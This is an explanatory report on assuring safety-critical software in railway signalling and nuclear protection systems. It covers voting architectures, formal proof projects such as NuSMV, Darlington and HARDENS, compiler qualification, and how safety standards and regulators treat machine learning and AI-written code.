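Most safety platforms have run applications from the company that built the platform. Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership, tried running one company's application on another's platform in a laboratory, with the Swiss railway SBB leading the work. *Demonstrator implementation phase 3 concluded, and test results consolidated* (Martin, Lindenmaier and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers took an ETCS on-board application made by the French company Clearsy and moved it to Hitachi's TAS Platform.

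The application ran as three copies in a two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement, connected to simulators for the track, the train and the radio. When one copy failed, the platform detected it, continued with the other two and brought the failed one back once it had recovered. If the failed copy had been handling the radio link, a healthy one automatically re-established the connection. Europe's Rail's *Onboard platform blueprint for later EU RAIL phases established and disseminated* (2026) adds that the application behaved as expected in normal and degraded operation.

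This is good evidence that a supplier can write a train-control program without also building the fault detection underneath it, but it doesn't show that the combination meets SIL 4. The tests took place in a laboratory, and contributors from Hitachi and the railways wrote the report on them. Martin and colleagues recommend taking the results to standards and certification bodies to work out what evidence such a combination would need.

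They also list what the project did not fully carry out:

- running the application on different kinds of hardware;
- testing the security of the new radio system from end to end;
- updating the software of a whole fleet by radio;
- exchanging diagnostic data with trackside systems.

The project examined software updates and security mostly on paper. The hardware gap matters most for the argument about voting, because identical computers can share design faults. The update gap matters for Linux because it needs regular security fixes, and each fix could change behaviour that the middleware relies on.

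Radio messages can arrive late, out of order, twice or not at all, and either the platform supplier or the application supplier could be responsible for protecting against this. Martin and colleagues found that if the platform provides the protection, its designers must tie it closely to the supervision of the application. They recommend that the application use a standard safety protocol instead, with the platform helping but taking no safety responsibility. The Cambrian line showed the danger of dividing a function between two teams when neither establishes that the whole of it is safe.

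### Why nuclear regulators want more than a vote

A railway can usually respond to a detected fault by stopping trains. A reactor trip is similar, since cutting the current drops the control rods. But the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so emergency cooling may have to run for days, and a cooling system that detects its own failure and switches off has not reached a safe state. An architecture that turns every software fault into a stop is therefore not enough for such functions, which also need a way to keep running after a fault.

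The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also gives less credit for protection placed above an unexamined operating system. Its requirements for reused code apply to any pre-existing software in a platform, so a licensee that put Linux under a voting layer in a trip computer would still have to examine Linux as if it were new code. The licensee would also have to identify every platform feature that adds complexity without serving a requirement and justify it with respect to safety, and a general-purpose kernel has a great many such features.

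The Task Force treats shared platforms as a hazard in their own right. If a plant uses the same platform in systems that are supposed to be independent, a platform fault could disable them together, and the safety case must address this. The railway plans, by contrast, put more applications on the same computers to save money. Both approaches can be reasonable, but a licensee that ran a main protection system and its backup on the same computers would undermine the reason for having a backup. For this reason, the designers at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C included systems without computers, and Limerick's second system uses a different platform.

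American policy on diversity dates from 1993, when the NRC's commissioners decided that applicants must assess whether a common-cause software failure could defeat a digital protection system. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or a different function that gave adequate protection. The alternative did not have to meet the same quality standards as the main system, as long as it was good enough for the job. It could be manual if operators had time to act.

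In May 2023, the commissioners relaxed this policy. An applicant may now use a risk analysis to justify other measures, or to show that no separate automatic system is necessary. This partly meets the American operators' demand that risk be given more weight. The control room still needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and unlikely to fail with it, unless the applicant can show that the plant is equally safe without them.

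## Mathematical proof and open tools

Voting between computers cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. Engineers can look for such a mistake in the program itself using formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to describe and analyse a system. A proof can cover every possible input, but it establishes only the properties that someone has specified.

### A two-out-of-four vote, specified and proved

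The voting rule of the EPR's protection system is small enough to prove by hand. Let a, b, c and d each be true when the corresponding division sends a partial trigger. The specification requires a trip exactly when at least one of the six possible pairs is complete:

TRIP = (a and b) or (a and c) or (a and d) or (b and c) or (b and d) or (c and d)

A programmer might write a shorter version, with seven logical operations instead of eleven:

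trip = (a and b) or (c and d) or ((a or b) and (c or d))

Multiplying out the last term gives the pairs a–c, a–d, b–c and b–d. The first two terms give the remaining pairs, so the formulas agree in all 16 cases.

If the programmer forgot the first two terms, the result would be the rule that the old analog system at Limerick follows. A checking tool would reject it and return a counterexample in which a and b are true, c and d are false, and the reactor does not trip.

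Testing every combination of four 32-bit sensor readings would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cases. The proof still needs only 16, because the result depends only on whether each reading has crossed the setpoint.

If a trip must continue until an operator resets it, even after the pressure falls, the specification above is wrong, because it cancels the trip as soon as one of two triggers disappears. The proof is still sound, but it shows only that the program follows that specification.

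Engineers can express the missing requirement in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment":

- G (at least two triggers → TRIP)
- G ((TRIP and X not RESET) → X TRIP)

The short program satisfies the first rule but fails the second, because it has no memory. Adding "or (trip in the previous cycle and not reset)" corrects it. But a program that always ordered a trip would also satisfy both rules, so the specification needs a third rule against tripping without a cause.

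Even then, the proof assumes that the setpoint is right and that the compiler and processor carry out the program as written. Under the rules, triggers also count only if they are present at the same moment. If two divisions each send a one-cycle trigger, but in different cycles, the program can satisfy every rule without tripping the reactor.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software writes in chapter 1.9 of the common position that mathematical analysis can only compare a system with some reference, which may not reflect what nuclear safety needs. On the Cambrian line, a proof that the speed-limit server met its specification would not have revealed the requirement missing from that specification.

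### What NuSMV found in Finland

Finnish engineers have checked nuclear control logic in this way since 2008, using the open-source model checker NuSMV. A model checker takes a model of a system and a rule in temporal logic, and determines whether any reachable state or sequence of states breaks the rule. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) describes work by the Finnish research centre VTT on three projects: the EPR at Olkiluoto, the replacement of control systems at the two Loviisa reactors, and the early design of a plant at Hanhikivi.

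By 2020, VTT had found 66 design faults that its clients confirmed. Many had more than one of these features:

| Feature of the fault | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| It could start equipment needlessly | 22 |
| It depended on the timing of events to within milliseconds | 20 |
| A wrong or badly timed operator action was a main cause | 18 |
| It arose from several systems acting together | 8 |
| It left an output permanently frozen | 5 |

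Ten of the 66 were found using rules of the same form as the second one above. Their possible effects ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. At Loviisa, the results led to changes in the reactor trip system and the power control system.

In a simplified example from Pakonen, a safety function uses a high control setpoint while the temperature is high and should let the operator reset it to a low one once the temperature is normal. If the operator presses reset while the temperature is still high, the high setpoint stays in force even after the temperature returns to normal. A tester might never try this, because pressing reset at that moment makes little sense.

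The original model had 56 function blocks and 6.6 × 10¹³ reachable states. Visiting them at a million per second would take about two years. NuSMV took 5 to 15 seconds because it represents large sets of states with compact formulas instead of visiting each state.

The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, which commissioned the Olkiluoto work, considers model checking very effective at finding defects that test rigs and plant simulators may miss. It also values finding faults that don't directly affect safety, because they are evidence of the quality of the development process. The plant owner Fortum values finding faults early, since major changes to safety systems need the regulator's approval.

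The count of 66 does not indicate how many faults remained, because VTT checked only selected functions and, in its commercial projects, assumed that the hardware worked perfectly. In later research, VTT and Aalto University added single hardware failures to the models with almost no increase in computing time. An analyst has to review every counterexample, because the mistake may be in the model or the rule rather than the design.

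### Darlington's shutdown systems

Engineers used proof twice at Darlington, a nuclear power station in Ontario, with very different results. The station's two shutdown systems were the first in Canada to use computers, and its owner, Ontario Hydro, had to reconstruct mathematical specifications from the finished software to get the regulator's approval. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, argue that this would have been difficult with any formal method, because nobody had written the software with proof in mind. Most existing open-source libraries present the same difficulty.

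When Ontario Hydro redesigned the software in the 1990s, it made proof part of development. Engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables, with a condition and its result in each row. Checking that the rows cover every case and that no two rows apply at once catches many mistakes. If one row specifies a trip above 100 bar and another specifies no trip below 100 bar, the table does not cover a pressure of exactly 100 bar.

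The engineers then had to show that the sensors, software and outputs together meet the requirements. In Lawford and Wassyng's example, a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin becomes 3.4 volts at the sensor, then the number 2,785 in the computer, and finally 500 kelvin in the program. The loss of 0.3 kelvin is acceptable only if the requirements allow an error that large.

The trip computer for the first shutdown system had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 40,000 lines of code, including comments. Engineers divided the two designs into more than 200 blocks and proved roughly 70% of them against the requirements with the theorem prover PVS. They used careful manual arguments for the rest, which involved issues such as timing. A separate process compared the code with the design.

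Once the tools were in place, the team could rerun the proofs overnight after any change, and a failed proof pointed to what the change had affected. This would be useful for open-source code that changes often. But the team also repeated by hand everything it had done with the tools, because a fault in a tool could have hidden a fault in the software.

Lawford and Wassyng advise against presenting proof as a way to reduce testing. Proofs concern models of the system, whereas tests run the real one. Formal tools can reduce the effort of testing, for instance by generating a test for every cell of a table.

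### The B method on Paris Métro line 14

Engineers can also produce the code from the specification in small steps and prove each step correct. Matra Transport, later part of Siemens, used the B method this way for safety software on Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains.

In the B method, developers start with an abstract model and conditions that must always hold, such as "no two trains have permission to occupy the same section". The first model might allow the system to assign any free section to a train. The next version, called a refinement, might choose the nearest free section in the direction of travel. Tools list what developers must prove to show that the refinement still meets the original conditions. The last version is detailed enough for a tool to translate it into ordinary program code.

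A chain of proofs of this kind removes many opportunities for coding mistakes. The translator also becomes very important, because it runs after the last proof and its faults would not be caught by the earlier proofs.

### HARDENS: a trip system built in public

HARDENS applied refinement to the software and hardware of a demonstration reactor trip system. The software company Galois built the system for the NRC, which wanted to learn how models and proofs could support its reviews. The project's public repository, Galois' *HARDENS*, contains the models, proofs and code under an open-source licence, so anyone can rerun the proofs. The openETCS project had a similar idea for train control.

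Galois began with requirements in precise English, taken from the NRC's request for proposals and IEEE standards, and restated them in increasingly formal languages. The central model is written in Cryptol, a language that lets engineers run a model and prove statements about it. Tools generated some critical components from this model, and engineers wrote other versions by hand.

| Part | What Galois did |
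|---|---|
| Formal requirements | Proved that they are consistent and complete, and that some system could meet them all |
| Cryptol model of the system | Checked and proved it against the formal requirements |
| A few critical components | Proved that the generated and handwritten versions match the model and each other |
| Processor core | Proved that it follows the specification of the open RISC-V instruction set |
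| Complete system | Tested it in simulation with automatically generated tests |
| Chip with three processor cores | Sketched the design but had not yet built it |
| Security | Left it outside the project for the time being |

The table follows the repository's status report, which dates from partway through the project and calls the material "not a finalized product".

The generated and handwritten components were also meant to provide redundancy. But since Galois proved them equivalent, they share any mistake in the Cryptol model. Two versions can help only against errors introduced later, such as by a compiler, or against hardware failures.

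Galois reports in *How Do You Modernize Safety Critical Designs in Nuclear Power?* that it built the HARDENS system in nine months, entirely with open-source tools, and for "a tiny fraction" of what a typical protection system costs. It gives no amount. The comparison also favors HARDENS, because the price of a system for a real plant normally includes qualified equipment, site tests and licensing.

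### Gaps in the HARDENS safety case

A separate research team arranged the HARDENS evidence as a safety case to see how a regulator might evaluate it. Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, calls the project an impressive demonstration but notes that not everything was complete. The team raised four kinds of doubt:

- In places, Galois had rewritten one model in the language of the next without a formal proof that the meaning stayed the same.
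- Handwritten parts, such as the user interface and the self-test, raised questions about their requirements and specifications.
- The case had to deal with the requirements for independence, which come from IEEE 603.
- The links between the formal requirements and the NRC's original request were open to question.

Many traditional documents did not exist, but the repository contained instructions for generating them. The team assumed that evidence existed if someone could produce it by following those instructions. A licensing reviewer would probably want to examine the actual results. Bloomfield adds that some of the doubts might come from the team's misunderstandings or the project's limited scope.

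Birla and colleagues describe the gaps as mostly in secondary or supporting evidence. That is fair for missing documents but not for independence, which is central to a trip system.

The exercise did not assess whether HARDENS would be acceptable as a trip system, and no regulator has licensed it for any plant. The NRC has continued the research to address the gaps. Galois is also working with the agency on a follow-up called SAFEFRAME, which adds safety requirements and examines how reviewers could assess such a design.

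The NRC's long-term goal, according to the abstract of *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, is to find out whether this approach can give enough assurance without a diverse backup system. HARDENS alone cannot settle that, because a proof that starts from the requirements and models cannot rule out mistakes in them. A diverse backup also protects against those mistakes if it does not share them.

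### Why a compiler needs more evidence than an editor

Every project described here relied on software tools, and a faulty tool can undermine a correct proof. Tool qualification means showing that a tool can be trusted for its role in producing or checking safety software. IEC 61508 divides tools into three classes, and EN 50128 introduced tool classes in its 2011 edition, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur.

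| Class | What a fault in the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | It cannot itself change the running program or hide a fault in it | Text editor, requirements database |
| T2 | It can hide a mistake but cannot create one in the program | Model checker, static analyser, test coverage tool |
| T3 | It can put a mistake into the running program | Compiler, code generator |

Suppose a source program sends a partial trigger when pressure is greater than or equal to the setpoint, but the compiler turns this into "greater than". A reading exactly at the setpoint then produces no trigger. The source code and its reviews and proofs are still correct, but all four divisions run the wrong program. If a text editor dropped the "or equal to", the mistake would appear in the source code, where review or proof could reveal it.

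According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Tool qualification*, once the source code meets its integrity level, whether the finished program also meets it depends directly on the compiler.

IEC 61508 requires T2 and T3 tools to have a specification or manual that defines their behaviour and limits. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to that document, based on validation and successful use in similar projects. Without this evidence, the project must control the effects of possible tool faults another way.

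### Qualifying the Rust compiler

Rust is an open-source programming language designed to prevent common memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. The German company Ferrous Systems maintains Ferrocene, a version of the Rust compiler for safety-critical projects.

The first obstacle was that Rust had no official specification against which to judge the compiler. Ferrous Systems and the software company AdaCore wrote a specification in 2022. The qualification used it as the reference for the compiler (Florian, *Ferrocene update*). Ferrous Systems later donated the text to the Rust Project, the community that develops the language (Rust Foundation, *Ferrous Systems Donates Ferrocene Language Specification to Rust Project*).

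According to Florian, in *Qualifying Rust without forking*, the company takes in changes from the main project every day rather than developing a separate compiler, and it runs its full set of tests on every build. The Rust Project already had a similar rule that a change must pass the tests before it enters the main code. Gilcher and Bovensiepen (2024) report that the compiler was already very thoroughly tested and that the community's processes suited high-assurance work. Qualifying a particular version still takes considerable human effort, so not every version is qualified.

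The certification company TÜV SÜD qualified the first version of Ferrocene in October 2023. Florian and Pietro's *Officially Qualified* gave its level under IEC 61508 as SIL 4. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!* (2026) lists a lower current level, SIL 3, and offers support for customers who need SIL 4. Those customers therefore have to supply additional evidence.

An engineer also has to check which parts the qualification covers:

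- **Processor and options.** The qualification applies to particular combinations of processor, compiler settings and the computer that runs the compiler.
- **Build tool.** Cargo, the program that normally downloads libraries and starts the compiler, is not qualified, according to training material from Ferrous Systems. A project can call the compiler from a simple script instead.
- **Known faults.** The company's list of known problems comes with a subscription, which costs €240 per user per year. The signed qualification documents are available on request.
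- **Railways.** In 2024, Ferrous Systems described railway qualification as planned, and the 2026 announcement does not list it. A project under EN 50716 can use the IEC 61508 evidence but has to justify it.

Ferrocene is better evidence about community development than ThreadX, which a company wrote and certified before giving it away. Ferrocene's assessor accepted a compiler that an open community had written and was still developing. However, the compiler does not run on the train or in the reactor, and engineers can check its output before anyone depends on it.

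The core library is a more direct test because its code becomes part of the finished program. By 2026, a subset of it was certified for SIL 2, but a SIL 3 program needs further evidence even for the certified functions. The compiler can warn programmers who call functions outside that subset. The Rust Project stresses that certification applies to each product and set of tools, not to the language.

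### The regulators' reservations and the replies

In chapter 1.5, the Task Force welcomes tools because they reduce manual work and the errors that come with it. But it warns that faults that tools introduce can cause common-cause failures, and that a tool's certificate may not give enough confidence without independent checks of the tool's output.

For a safety system, a licensee must verify what a compiler or code generator produces and validate it on the real equipment. The licensee may omit further review of the output only with a special justification, which must include evidence that the tool accepts only syntactically valid input and preserves its meaning throughout the translation.

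A proof about the compiler would be strong evidence that the second condition is met. HARDENS allows the use of CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. Ferrocene's qualification relies on tests, so a licensee using it for category A would probably still have to compare the machine code with the source, as engineers did at Sizewell B.

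Lawford and Wassyng propose using two different tools for the same proof, so that checking the tools takes less effort. If a fault in one tool would probably not affect the other, each needs less evidence, and nobody has to repeat the work by hand. Using two tools does not help if engineers give both the same wrong specification.

Another reservation about formal methods in Chapter 1.9 is that plant engineers may not understand the specifications and so may miss errors in them. The Task Force requires notation that all the technical staff involved can understand. Darlington's tables met this need well because operators and engineers could read them. In Finland, Pakonen found that a small set of standard patterns covered a large share of the rules VTT had written. Birla and colleagues nevertheless concede that the methods behind HARDENS may be difficult for people in the nuclear industry.

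Some requirements, such as ease of use and maintenance, cannot be expressed formally, so the licensee has to identify them and cover them by other means. It also has to find scarce specialists and pay for training before seeing any benefit. The best argument for this investment is that it pays off over repeated changes, as with the overnight proofs at Darlington, but a plant that rarely changes its software gains less.

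The hardest condition for newcomers to meet is that a licensee must have objective evidence that the method was used successfully in a comparable earlier application. Finnish licensees can cite years of work with NuSMV, and Ontario Hydro's successors can cite Darlington. The first licensee to adopt the whole HARDENS approach would have no precedent. It could create one by using the method in a less critical system first, or by adding the proofs to a conventional safety case that does not depend on them.

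## Machine learning and AI-written code under these rules

Artificial intelligence (AI) can be used in a safety project in three ways. A trained model can carry out part of the safety function, for example by recognising an obstacle on the track. An AI system can write or check ordinary code during development without running on the train or in the plant. Assessors can use AI to read a safety case or to search public code for flaws. The rules are strictest for trained models, which lack much of the evidence assessors normally expect.

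### What a trained model lacks

To build a machine-learning model, engineers write a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training algorithm changes these numbers until the program gives good answers on a set of examples. The program and the algorithm are ordinary software, so engineers can develop them to a safety standard. It is harder to apply such a standard to the parameters, because they determine how the model turns inputs into outputs but engineers do not write them.

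Nobody can write a complete specification for a model that reports from camera images whether the track ahead of a train is clear, because nobody can list everything that might lie on a track. CENELEC notes that machine learning is useful where truth tables and logic cannot fully express the requirements. The voting rule of a reactor trip system has only 16 cases to prove, whereas there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, and no simple rule reduces them to a few cases.

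An assessor cannot trace a requirement such as "detect a person lying between the rails" through a machine-learning model, because no particular parameter implements it. Reviewers can read the parameters but cannot tell from them how the model reaches its outputs, and static analysis does not help. Publishing the parameters under an open licence therefore adds much less evidence than publishing ordinary source code.

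That leaves the examples and the tests. Suppose 100 different rare situations each occur on one journey in 10,000, and engineers collect images from 20,000 journeys. Each situation has about a 14% chance of never appearing in the images, so 13 or 14 of them will probably be missing. In service, a train would meet one of these missing situations about once in 740 journeys. The model might handle it correctly, since training is meant to prepare it for new cases, but the training data give no direct evidence that it will.

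A model can also learn the wrong feature. If every track worker in the training examples wears orange, it may learn to detect orange clothing and miss a person in a grey coat. Small changes to an image, including deliberate ones, can alter its output because the model relies on statistical correlations, not causes.

### "Not recommended" in the railway standard

EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning in its table of software architecture techniques. It rates them "NR", or not recommended, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity.

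Machine learning is "not recommended" rather than banned. A team that uses it must record its reasons, and the assessor may accept them. The supplier must still develop the model's program, the training algorithm and the underlying platform to the standard, and must add measures that make the training trustworthy. CENELEC wrote in 2023 that no generally recognised good practice for this had emerged.

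Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, say that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI because it does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. This overstates the entry they cite, which is a recommendation and covers only AI used for fault correction.

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, with comments due by 26 June. It would leave the ratings as they are. CENELEC gives three reasons for this approach: people had misunderstood the AI provisions, standards for verifying AI in safety-critical uses are still immature, and clearer guidance would let developers explore AI where it is safe. The draft would make these changes:

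- The architecture table would apply to functions that run in service, and not directly to support tools or the production of source code and application data.
- A new note would confirm that tools in all three classes, T1 to T3, can contain AI.
- Projects would have guidance on recording the versions of models, data and outside services that a tool depends on.
- The annex on AI would cover generative AI, which can produce code, test cases and documents.

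The draft also omits a 2023 remark that only industries without requirements for rigorous software verification were then building AI into their products. CENELEC states that the amendment adds no technical requirements. In practice, the amendment would mainly stop people from thinking that "not recommended" applies to a programmer's AI assistant.

The draft's catalogue entry lists a related technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI systems. The report gives information but sets no requirements, so suppliers cannot claim compliance with it as they can with EN 50716.

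### What nuclear regulators expect

The nuclear common position has no chapter on AI, but the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software states that its positions and recommended practices "remain applicable" to AI, including machine learning. A licensee therefore cannot ask for easier rules on the grounds that the technology is new. A trained model used for a category A function would need a clear specification, an analysed design and verification at each phase, and current models cannot meet all these requirements.

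The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the British and American regulators published shared principles in 2024. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without people:

| | People can check the output before acting on it | People have little or no time to check |
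|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | More freedom to deploy | Operators must maintain the model and watch for declining performance |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Robust verification of every output, for example when AI helps design a safety system | The AI must work properly, or stronger systems must limit its failures |

The document states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and acceptance by one of the three regulators does not bind the others. In the regulators' view, no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They therefore rely on the system's architecture for safety. They advise using the simplest technology that will do the job and surrounding any AI with conventional systems that restrict its inputs and outputs.

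For instance, a model might suggest small changes in reactor power to save fuel. A conventional program would reject any change outside a fixed range, and a separate protection system would trip the reactor if a limit were crossed. The safety case could then rely on the conventional parts, much as the railway platforms described earlier rely on the software above Linux. This works only if every permitted output is safe in every plant state, whatever order the outputs come in.

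AI outside the safety systems can also raise the risk. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which causes more reactor trips. If demands on the protection system rise from one to ten a year, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, the expected number of unprotected events rises from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000 years.

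Regulators have since worked through such a case as an exercise. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the first cycle of RegLab, a project that examines how emerging technologies could affect the nuclear field. Participants developed a use case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, along with a mock safety and security case. All three regulators behind the 2024 principles support the project, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Such an exercise can show what evidence is missing, but it does not authorize any plant to use the system.

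### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats the two industries differently. Most of its duties do not apply directly to AI in railway products covered by the interoperability directive. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules under that directive. A signalling supplier therefore still works mainly from railway law and EN 50716.

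For energy, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The provider must then manage risks, control the quality of training data and keep detailed technical documentation, among other duties. The Act does not mention nuclear plants in this entry, so a licensee would have to establish whether it covers a particular model. A conventional trip program, which follows rules written by engineers, is not an AI system under the Act.

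These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Sovrano and Masetti expected the Act to open critical infrastructure to AI and to force a change in IEC 61508 by 2024, but CENELEC's 2026 draft keeps the existing ratings because mature standards are lacking. Complying with the Act would not establish a SIL in any case. Sovrano and Masetti note that the original proposal for the Act assigns systems to risk categories by their intended use, while IEC 61508 requires a quantified analysis of hazards and risk.

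### Does checking the output make the tool harmless?

A program written by an AI system can have a specification, a traceable design and readable logic, just as one written by a person can, but it has no author whose competence an assessor can judge.

Under EN 50716, when a tool replaces manual work, the project can show that the output is sound through the same steps it would apply to manual work. Code from an AI system can therefore go through the same review, testing and verification as a programmer's code. For T3 tools at SIL 1 to SIL 4, CENELEC requires evidence either that the output meets its specification or that the project detects failures in the output. Checking the output is one accepted way to provide this evidence.

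The standard sets conditions for justifying the use of a compiler that a project does not trust, and these conditions are also useful for AI. Tests must cover the generated code thoroughly, the checks must be able to detect the kinds of error the tool might make, and the project must repeat all the checks if the tool translates the program again. The second condition is harder to meet with an AI system because it can make almost any mistake a programmer can, including misunderstanding the requirement. The third is harder because the system may write a different program each time it receives the same request.

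Suppose the specification sets a trip limit of 160 bar in absolute pressure, but the sensor measures pressure relative to the atmosphere, so it reads about 1 bar lower. An AI system that overlooks the difference will write a program that trips at about 161 bar absolute. If the same system writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake, and the program will pass. Tests written by someone else, or a check against the sensor's manual, could expose the error. A second AI system might help too, but models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes, as the student programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

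Checking also takes longer than writing. An AI system can produce 10,000 lines in an afternoon, but examining them at the Sizewell B rate of 400 lines per person per year would take 25 person-years. AI can therefore remove much of the work of writing category A software, but most of the work of getting it accepted will remain unless checking becomes faster.

Reviewers may also become less careful. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that people who assume an AI system is always right can bypass the verification they are supposed to provide. If one generated function in 100 contains a dangerous mistake and reviewers catch 90% of these, one function in 1,000 remains dangerous. If months of good results make the reviewers complacent and they catch only half, five in 1,000 remain dangerous.

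AI-written proofs require the least trust in the tool, because a much simpler program can check every step. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, no matter how the AI found it or how many attempts it took. Using AI this way could reduce the specialist labour that made the methods used at Darlington expensive.

But the checker accepts any statement that follows from the definitions, including a useless one. Suppose engineers want a proof that the program orders a trip whenever two valid channels exceed the limit. If the AI defines "valid" so strictly that no reading qualifies, the statement is true of every program, even one that never trips the reactor. Someone who understands the plant must read the definitions and the final statement, and reject any assumption that the AI added to make the proof easier. This is far less work than reading the whole proof, but it takes the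 same knowledge as writing a good specification.

An independent check can replace trust in the AI for the properties it covers, but the project still has to trust the specification, the checker and the tools that build the final program. For a nuclear safety system, the common position already requires the licensee to verify a code generator's output. Using AI would change that duty little in principle, but the licensee would have much more to verify.

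A railway may need to change its interlocking 20 years after buying it, when the AI service that wrote the code no longer exists. CENELEC suggests keeping local copies and recording the versions of models that change over time. This is easier if a model's developers publish its parameters for download. Nobody can read the parameters, but the project only needs to run the same model again.

### AI for assessors and for finding flaws

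Regulators have started to use AI themselves. The NRC says it uses generative AI for tasks including preparing inspections and reviewing applications for power increases and licence renewals. Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, has said that the technology is shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Shorter reviews are not evidence of better quality, which the agency could measure by giving the AI old applications with known defects and counting the defects it misses.

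On the Cambrian line, a program that compared the system requirements with the software specification could have found the requirement missing from the specification in minutes. The comparison would not have shown that a requirement for separate data paths was also missing, because a reviewer, human or AI, could only have noticed that by asking how the display could be wrong.

AI can also search the code itself for flaws, and a reported flaw is usually easy to check. If an AI system reports that the checksum library described earlier skips the last byte of some messages, an engineer can test the library on one such message without having to trust the AI. Attackers can search open-source code this way too, so a supplier that chooses it has good reason to search it first.

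A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Engineers can measure how good the search is by error seeding, which means planting known faults in a copy of the program. EN 50716 recommends running tests on such a copy for software at SIL 1 to SIL 4. If an AI system finds all 20 planted faults, engineers can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of faults of that kind. To raise the 86% to 99% at the same confidence, it would have to find all of about 300 planted faults.

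The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. With open-source code, the AI may also have learned the original program from a public repository, and could spot the planted faults just because they differ from it. Engineers can reduce this problem by testing the AI on real faults that developers discovered after its training ended.

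## Who answers for open-source code, and what happens when it changes

Safety law requires somebody to answer for every program in a reactor trip system or an interlocking, and it determines what the authorities and the public can demand from whoever puts the code to use. Open-source licences disclaim warranty and liability, but this does not conflict with safety law because the disclaimers only limit what users can demand from the authors.

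### Who takes on the duty

In a nuclear plant, the licensee remains responsible. On European railways, the infrastructure manager is responsible for the safe operation of the signalling and the train operator for that of its trains, while manufacturers must supply equipment that meets the requirements. Codethink similarly says that because the licence for open-source code includes no claim of quality, whoever integrates the code has to decide whether it is fit for the purpose.

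A railway that buys a commercial operating system can negotiate deadlines for corrections, a right to audit the developers and compensation for faults. An integrator that uses volunteers' open-source code has no supplier it can hold to such a contract. Ahmann lists "Liability of a community?" among the common difficulties and notes that ordinary supplier management does not work with open-source maintainers, although a commercial provider may be liable.

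Because of this gap, companies charge to certify, maintain and accept liability for code that anyone can download. The GNU General Public License (GPL) expressly allows a distributor to offer a warranty for a fee. Such a contract is useful, but it only transfers financial liability and does not change the railway's duties to the safety authority. If a vendor limits its liability to €5 million and an accident costs €200 million, the railway and its insurers still have to pay the other €195 million.

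IEC 61508, EN 50716 and the nuclear common position do not ban open-source software, but a licensee or railway can refuse it in its own purchasing rules.

### Reporting defects in American nuclear plants

The US nuclear regulation 10 CFR Part 21 requires companies that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard". It covers components that perform safety functions, and related services such as design and testing.

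A company that discovers a deviation from the technical requirements normally has 60 days to evaluate it. If the evaluation finds a reportable defect, staff must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. Knowingly failing to do so can lead to a civil penalty for that person. The NRC's current overhaul of its regulations could change these details.

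Part 21 exempts suppliers of ordinary commercial products. Whoever puts such a product through commercial-grade dedication must evaluate and report its defects. A company that dedicated a pressure transmitter containing ThreadX therefore has this duty, while a volunteer who wrote part of ThreadX does not.

If a user reports on the project's public website that a timer stops after 49 days of continuous running, the company has to find out whether its transmitter uses that timer and what would happen in a plant if it stopped. But the 60 days start only when the company has documented the deviation, so they may never start if the company doesn't read the project's fault reports. A purchase contract can require a commercial supplier to warn the company about faults, but for open-source code the company has to assign somebody to watch for warnings.

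### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates security against attack, not functional safety. It covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU if their expected use involves a data connection. It exempts several product groups that have their own rules, including cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment, but not railway or nuclear equipment. Suppliers to a plant in Finland or France therefore have to consider it, whereas Hinkley Point C is outside the EU.

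The Act gives the people around an open-source program very different duties:

| Role | Example | Main duties | Fines under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A company that sells an interlocking containing open-source code | Secure design, risk assessment, technical documentation, security updates and reporting | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source steward | A foundation that gives sustained support to a library meant for commercial products | A documented security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting | None |
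| Contributor | A programmer who sends a correction to a project that others control | None | None |

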